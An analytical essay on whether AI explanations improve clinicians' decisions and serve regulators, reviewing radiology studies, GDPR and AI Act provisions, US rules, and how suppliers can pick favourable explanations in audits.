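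This experiment gives a hospital reason to ask a language model to reason step by step, since doing so gave radiologists better advice. It's less clear that reading the reasoning improved their judgement. The experiment also didn't test whether the written steps were faithful to how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis, and the researchers note that such explanations can be unfaithful.

### Two small studies with specialists

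An explanation that is part of the model's calculation can still mislead. *Proto-Caps* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that assesses whether a lung nodule is malignant. The network compares features that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its edge is, with prototypes from the training images, then calculates the malignancy score from the closest ones.

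Six radiologists diagnosed nodules using the malignancy prediction alone, the prediction with feature scores, or the prediction with both feature scores and prototype images. The explanations increased the radiologists' accuracy when the prediction was right and tended to lower it when the prediction was wrong. The radiologists said the explanations matched their diagnostic criteria and gave useful guidance.

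The study had only six participants, so the size of these effects is very uncertain, but the pattern suggests that more faithful explanations wouldn't remove overreliance. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may show the features a radiologist expects to see in a malignant nodule, which makes the prediction more convincing. Gallée and colleagues propose using the network mainly during development and testing. In the clinic, it would issue a warning only when a radiologist appeared to have missed a malignant nodule. Radiologists would then make most decisions without seeing an explanation, though a mistaken warning could still persuade them.

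In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten British radiologists to determine how far lung cancers had spread, using PET-CT scans, which show both anatomy and the uptake of a radioactive sugar. Each radiologist staged three cancers and could revise each stage twice, first after seeing a simulated AI system's recommendation and again after seeing its explanation. The explanation was a heat map for one case, a plot of learned features for another and a decision tree for the third.

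The radiologists rated themselves more likely, on a five-point scale, to adopt a system with any of these explanations than one without. Six of the ten preferred the heat map. But across the 30 cases, only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation. This could mean that the explanations had little influence, or that the radiologists already had the information they needed from the recommendation alone.

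Baskerville and colleagues claim that explanations help radiologists detect errors and decide between their own judgement and the model's. Their evidence is interviews and ratings, and they report no diagnostic accuracy. They tested usefulness by checking whether the typical rating was above 1, the lowest point on the scale, so even lukewarm ratings would count as evidence that an explanation was useful.

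### The studies together

The experiments differ in how well they can answer the question of whether explanations improve decisions.

| Study | Clinicians | Wrong advice included | Same advice without explanation | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestAId experiment | 220 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gaube and colleagues | 223 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85, including students | Yes | Yes | Yes |
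| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 | Yes | Partly, as the advice differed | Yes |
| Gallée and colleagues | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baskerville and colleagues | 10 | Yes | Yes, shown first | No |

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a larger set of 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen of these measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline.

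Three of the five favourable studies provide only limited evidence that explanations help. The ChestAId experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show that having them is better than having none. The experiment by Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice. Senoner and colleagues (2024) found better performance overall but worse performance when the AI was wrong, much like the results for the invented explanation at the hospital with the more accurate model. The other two studies concerned a retinal disease and screening for strep throat.

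The six studies with no effect include *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), a randomised survey in which clinicians diagnosed patients from case descriptions, sometimes with the help of a deliberately biased model. It tested whether clinicians who see a model relying on the wrong thing will reject its advice, which is one of the main hopes for explanations. According to Jackson and colleagues, incorrect advice lowered the clinicians' performance, and explanations had no overall effect on it. Clinicians may not recognise a model's bias even when an explanation shows it correctly.

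One of the two harmful results was in skin cancer diagnosis, and the other was among specialist optometrists who saw ambiguous output from a deep-learning system. Jackson and colleagues cite the optometrists' study as a case in which clinicians can do worse with help from AI than alone. This happens when the advice is wrong often enough and clinicians trust it too much.

In two studies, however, one on COVID-19 diagnosis and one on suicide prevention, explanations lowered clinicians' trust in incorrect advice. Lower trust is useful only if it leads clinicians to reject more of the wrong advice, which has to be measured separately.

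The count also gives a small study the same weight as a large one, and combines very different explanations. Jackson and colleagues searched for studies only up to May 2025, so the review doesn't cover the experiments from 2026. Only two of its 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, only one followed clinicians over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance. Clinicians who use a system every day might learn when to distrust its explanations, or they might stop reading them. In interviews by Naiseh and colleagues (2021), doctors and pharmacists sometimes skipped explanations that seemed redundant or slow to read, and sometimes used explanations only to confirm what they already thought.

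On this evidence, a hospital shouldn't assume that explanations will improve its clinicians' decisions. It should also be wary of a trial that reports only an increase in average accuracy, because clinicians' overreliance on the model may have increased too.

### Can an explanation reassure a doctor about one patient?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) had already argued, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, that it can't. They begin with the gap between what an explanation shows and what a doctor concludes from it. A heat map shows where a network responded but not to what, so the doctor has to supply the reason herself, and she will tend to assume that the network responded to what she would have looked for.

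The explanation can also be wrong when the prediction is right. If a heat map highlights a strange place, the doctor doesn't know whether to distrust the prediction or the heat map. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want hospitals to rely on validation, thorough testing of a model's accuracy on many patients, including patients from other hospitals. They still think explanations can help developers and auditors find faults in a model.

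A small calculation shows what it would take for an explanation to reassure a doctor. Suppose 80% of a model's flags are right, and 90% of the right flags come with an explanation that looks sensible. If 75% of the wrong flags do too, a sensible explanation raises the probability that a flag is right from 80% to only 83%:

(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.75) = 0.83

If only 30% of the wrong flags come with a sensible explanation, the probability rises to 92%. The doctor can't tell from the explanation which of these situations she is in. Before explanations can reassure anyone, somebody has to collect many cases with known outcomes and count how often wrong predictions come with sensible explanations.

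One reply is that explanations do contain some of this information. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, three experienced radiologists generally rated explanations of wrong advice much lower for factual correctness. In principle, a reader who recognised the poor explanations could have used them to catch errors. But the participants who saw the explanations during the experiment were no more accurate overall, so the information may be available only to experienced readers, who need the advice least.

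Another reply is that validation measures average performance, whereas a doctor has to treat one patient. Validation can show that a model is right for 90% of patients, but not which patients are in the other 10%. An explanation can help if the doctor has information that the model lacks, such as the triage patient's chronic lung disease. In that case, the explanation only has to show that the flag depended on the oxygen reading, not that the model is generally reliable.

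This is a good objection to the idea that validation is enough. The claim about reassurance still holds, because a prediction can be wrong even when its explanation gives a doctor no reason to doubt it. The objection also points to a gap in the evidence, since most of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed used images or videos, where clinicians and models mostly look at the same information. An explanation should be more useful when the clinician knows facts from the patient's history that the model lacks. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians such facts in some cases and not in others.

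Defenders of explanations can also argue that an accurate model is useless if clinicians ignore it. Jackson and colleagues cite two deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement, and patients' outcomes didn't change. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. When a model is more accurate than its users, an explanation that persuades them to follow it can improve care, even if it doesn't help them recognise errors.

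But this argument also depends on validation, because persuasion is only safe if the model's advice is accurate enough. The invented explanation from the pneumonia example makes doctors accept right advice 10 percentage points more often and wrong advice 25 points more often. It therefore does more harm than good once the model's accuracy falls below about 71%. A hospital would have to know how accurate the model is on its own patients before showing such an explanation to its doctors.

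## What explanations can show a regulator

A hospital can test a model on its own patients, but a regulator's decision may affect every hospital that buys the model. Explanations can inform three kinds of legal decision: whether to approve a system, whether a person has received adequate reasons for a decision, and whether a suspected fault is real. An explanation that is useful for one may be nearly useless for another.

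### Approval, reasons and investigation

A regulator approves a system for every case it will handle. A readable model helps because the regulator can inspect all of it. For a black box, the regulator mainly needs accuracy figures for many patients, including separate figures for different groups. Prototypes of the training data could also help by showing which kinds of patient the developers had in mind.

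Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, separates questions about how a model works from questions about how people designed, tested and governed it. He calls the latter questions of transparency and treats explanations of the model as secondary in answering them. An approval decision depends mostly on the transparency questions.

A person who wants reasons needs an explanation she can check and challenge. A counterfactual or a short list of features can work, because she can dispute a recorded value. A heat map is rarely enough, since it doesn't show what the network found in the bright area. Showing her similar cases would disclose other people's data.

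An investigator needs records as well as explanations. Suppose a patient dies after the triage model failed to flag her, and the supplier has since updated the model. An explanation calculated with the new version would not describe the model that assessed her. Without the right data, nobody can compute an explanation after the event, a problem Mittelstadt calls traceability. If the hospital has kept the patient's inputs and the old version of the model, the investigator can change one input at a time and see which changes would have led the model to flag her.

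### Meaningful information about the logic involved

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disputed for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage without the binding force of an article. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the GDPR created no general right to an explanation and that the courts would have to settle the details.

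The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score, but according to the Austrian court that score indicated very good credit standing.

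The judges held that Article 15 gives people like CK a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation therefore has to be accurate as well as easy to understand. If the refusal was based on a different score from the one CK received, the company has to explain how it arrived at the score used for the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. He also wanted a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible. A system's complexity also doesn't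 excuse a company from explaining it.

For a credit profile, the judges suggested that a national court could accept information on how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. But a counterfactual may not meet the duty to describe the procedure actually applied, since very different models can produce the same one. The judgment also refers to how much a variation would matter, so one favourable example may not be enough.

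The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake was incompatible with the GDPR. The person could therefore receive a short explanation and the authority fuller material, and the authority could check one against the other.

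A doctor who considers the triage flag but decides for herself is probably not making a solely automated decision. The boundary is less clear if staff almost always follow the flag. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that in 2023 the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. That case concerned contracts, so it doesn't settle how the rule applies in an emergency department.

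### The AI Act and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements to systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 13, as adopted, these systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can interpret the output, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard it when necessary.

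Neither article prescribes heat maps, feature scores or any other form of explanation. Bordt and colleagues, who studied the draft, thought Article 13 required transparency but not necessarily an explanation as computer scientists understand the term. A supplier could meet much of the duty with clear instructions and accuracy figures. An explanation could make oversight harder, because in several experiments explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

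Article 86 comes closer to a right to reasons. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, it lets people ask the organisation that made a decision to explain the decision's main elements and the AI system's role in it. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR rule, it also covers decisions that aren't solely automated. But a hospital might explain the system's role in a decision without revealing much about the model.

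The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. It would therefore cover the triage model, but not a radiograph classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the amendments as targeted and the Act's core obligations as unchanged.

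| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 for regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, but with the difficulty below |

The amended list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't postpone Article 86. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether a patient can use the Article 86 right to an explanation before then.

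Many older systems will be exempt from the new duties for longer. A supplier that lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without complying, provided the design doesn't change significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a triage system in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

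### Independent review by a clinician

In the United States, whether clinical software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether it explains its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports health professionals' decisions. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images, so a radiograph classifier isn't exempt even if it provides a heat map.

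The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in its non-binding guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. For independent review, the FDA looks for a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and how the developers validated it.

A feature attribution alone would be a weak basis for such a review. If the display reads "oxygen 0.36", the doctor can check the oxygen reading, but she can't tell whether 0.36 is the right score for low oxygen. The triage formula is easier to review because she can compare its four risks with published outcomes and her own experience, though a doctor with only a minute to spare may not do so. Whether the formula would be exempt also depends on the other conditions.

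In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator also published joint transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles describe transparency as clear communication about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. The regulators thus don't assume that every device will have an explanation of its model's logic. These recommendations create no legal duties.

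### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. A lender must state the principal reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with the applicant's credit limits, and can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. Four reasons are generally enough.

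This is roughly a feature attribution cut down to its highest-ranked items. The applicant can see from it which facts to check, but not how much lower her balances would have to be. She could learn that from the changed inputs the Court of Justice suggested, though these might leave out other facts that counted against her.

Regulation B also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. Its official interpretation allows them to compare an applicant with those who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons.

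| | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 10 |
| Average of those who just passed | 22 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 18 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, her main weakness is payment history, where she is 10 points behind. Compared with all applicants, it is income, where she is 15 points behind. Both reasons are true, but the first is probably more useful to her because it indicates what separated her from approval. A lender worried about complaints over its use of payment history could cite income instead.

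### When the supplier's interests conflict with the recipient's

Bordt and colleagues argue that this kind of choice makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for many of their legal uses. They distinguish cooperative contexts, in which everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the supplier and the recipient have opposing interests. A developer debugging her own model is in a cooperative context, while a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue is in an adversarial one.

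They count medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree", because a company that makes a tool for detecting skin cancer wants to help the doctors who use it. The supplier of the triage model and the doctor both want patients to do well, but their interests may quickly diverge if a family brings a claim or a regulator considers withdrawing the product.

The argument starts from the premise that a complicated model has many properties an explanation could truthfully describe, none of which is the single true reason for its output. The supplier chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and often the reference data, and each choice can alter the explanation. Outsiders can reject absurd choices but usually can't show that one reasonable choice is more correct than another. A supplier can therefore select a favourable explanation without saying anything false.

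The triage patient's SHAP scores, which depend on the reference population, illustrate this.

| Reference population | Score for age | Score for oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| The whole department | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Patients over 65, one fifth with low oxygen | 0 | 0.40 |
| Patients with low oxygen, half of them over 65 | 0.20 | 0 |

A supplier accused of age discrimination could report the second row and argue that comparing an older patient with her peers is reasonable. Age scores zero there because everyone in the comparison is over 65, although the model would not have flagged a younger patient with the same oxygen reading. Bordt and colleagues give a similar example with two population groups, where changing the reference data moves almost the whole score from one feature to the other.

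They also found many counterfactuals to choose from in standard data sets. With a common black-box model and German credit data, each applicant had more than 100. When they generated counterfactuals for one applicant from a gradient-boosted tree, fewer than half also worked for a logistic regression that made the same decision.

The choice of model alone can change the explanation. On a diabetes data set, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none.

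These examples show that suppliers can choose between explanations, but not that they exploit this freedom. Some of the comparisons also concern only one individual. Still, a regulator can't rule out exploitation by reading the explanation, because one chosen to suit the supplier looks the same as one chosen in good faith.

Dun & Bradstreet's case involved a more basic problem than ambiguity. If the Austrian court was right about the facts, the company gave CK a score that contradicted the one behind the refusal. A ban on false explanations would cover that, but it wouldn't stop a company from picking the most convenient true explanation.

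### Three ways to limit the supplier's choice

A regulator could set the explanation method in advance. For the triage model, it might require SHAP scores calculated against all the department's patients from the previous year. The supplier could not then switch to a comparison with patients over 65 after a complaint about age. A set method would also make explanations from different suppliers easier to compare.

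This would remove many of the choices but not all. A supplier could train ten equally accurate models and submit the one whose explanations looked best under the required method. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could easily object to a model that performs well on new cases. A supplier that knew the method could also design a model for which it gave misleading explanations.

Another reply is to give the auditor access to the model so that she can check whether the supplier's explanations match its behaviour. Bordt and colleagues respond that an auditor who can run the model no longer needs the supplier's explanations, because she can choose her own test cases and compare error rates. Even with full access to the source code and training data, she couldn't tell which of several reasonable explanations is correct.

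Bordt and colleagues are right about the supplier's explanations, but they go too far in calling explanations "useless" once an auditor can run the model. A test needs a hypothesis, and explanations can suggest one. Heat maps, for example, led DeGrave and colleagues to test the side markers on radiographs. An auditor can use explanations in the same way if she selects the method herself and treats the results as leads. Bordt and colleagues partly accept this, since they allow that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods. Their main concern is that the examiner, not the supplier, designs and runs the tests.

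The supplier could also certify how the model behaves on all inputs near the patient's, as in the explanation cards of Günther and colleagues. If the supplier certifies that the model flags no patient over 65 with a saturation of 92% or more, one counterexample would disprove the claim, and an auditor with access to the model could search for one.

Certification makes it harder to mislead people about nearby cases, but the supplier still decides which neighbourhoods to certify. A certificate also describes only the model, so if the model treats every reading of 92% alike, the certificate remains true even when that reading is wrong for some patients.

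Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society is unwilling to give suppliers any discretion, it has to forbid black boxes and use readable models instead. They expect readable models to be less open to manipulation but say this needs more research. The triage formula suggests why they might be right, since anyone who has it can see that being over 65 raises the risk, whichever row of SHAP scores the supplier reports. Readability doesn't remove the ambiguity in the scores themselves, because all three rows come from this readable model.

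### An audit in which every explanation looks innocent

Suppose a regulator audits the triage model using records of 2,000 patients over 65, half from group A and half from group B. The groups are equally ill. In each group, 200 patients have low oxygen, of whom 160 deteriorate, and 800 have normal oxygen, of whom 240 deteriorate. These rates match the model's predicted risks of 0.80 and 0.30.

The hospital's oxygen sensor works correctly for group A but reads too high for group B. It records half of the low values in group B as normal, regardless of whether the patient later deteriorates.

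| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| All patients who deteriorate | 400 | 400 |
| Deteriorating patients without a flag | 240 (60%) | 320 (80%) |

The model flags 40% of the patients who deteriorate in group A but only 20% of those in group B. None of the explanations reveals this. Group membership isn't an input, so its score is zero if the software uses marginal SHAP. With the department population used earlier as the baseline, every unflagged patient in the audit gets the same two SHAP scores, about 0.11 for age and −0.09 for oxygen. They also all get the same counterfactual: "With a low oxygen reading, the model would have flagged you."

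All these statements are faithful to the model. The auditor could read all 1,700 explanations for unflagged patients and find nothing wrong, because the fault is in how the readings relate to the patients' actual condition. To find it, she has to combine the model's outputs with data on patients' outcomes and group membership.

She also has to choose the right measure. If the supplier reports only how often flags are correct, the figure is 80% for both groups and the system looks fair. The gap appears when she compares the share of deteriorating patients the model flags in each group, a measure known as equal opportunity. It also appears under demographic parity, which compares the share of all patients flagged, here 20% and 10%. Performance audits are therefore open to selective reporting too, so the auditor should choose the measures before the supplier presents its results.

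The audit also needs enough patients. With 400 deteriorating patients in each group, the 20-point gap is about six times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With 40 in each group, the gap would be only about twice its standard error, so a small hospital might need to pool its records with other hospitals.

Once the audit has found the gap, explanations can help find the cause. The counterfactuals show that a low oxygen reading would have triggered a flag for each of the missed patients over 65. Investigators could then compare the sensor's readings with blood samples from both groups. If they had started with one missed patient's explanation, they would have had no particular reason to suspect the sensor, since many patients with normal oxygen also deteriorate.

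### Access to the evidence for an audit

An audit like this requires data on group membership, which may be among the most sensitive data a hospital holds. The Omnibus added Article 4a to the European Union's AI Act. This article allows suppliers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The permission also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as other AI systems, under similar conditions.

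One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. This protects patients, but the supplier or the hospital will usually have to carry out the check under this provision. The same company could then choose both the explanation and the measure of fairness. An outside auditor who wanted the underlying records would need another legal basis.

Article 77 offers a partial remedy. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone has broken the law, under the 2024 text they can ask the authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system. This is close to the direct testing that Bordt and colleagues recommend. But the Future of Privacy Forum reported in 2026 that several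 member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise such systems.
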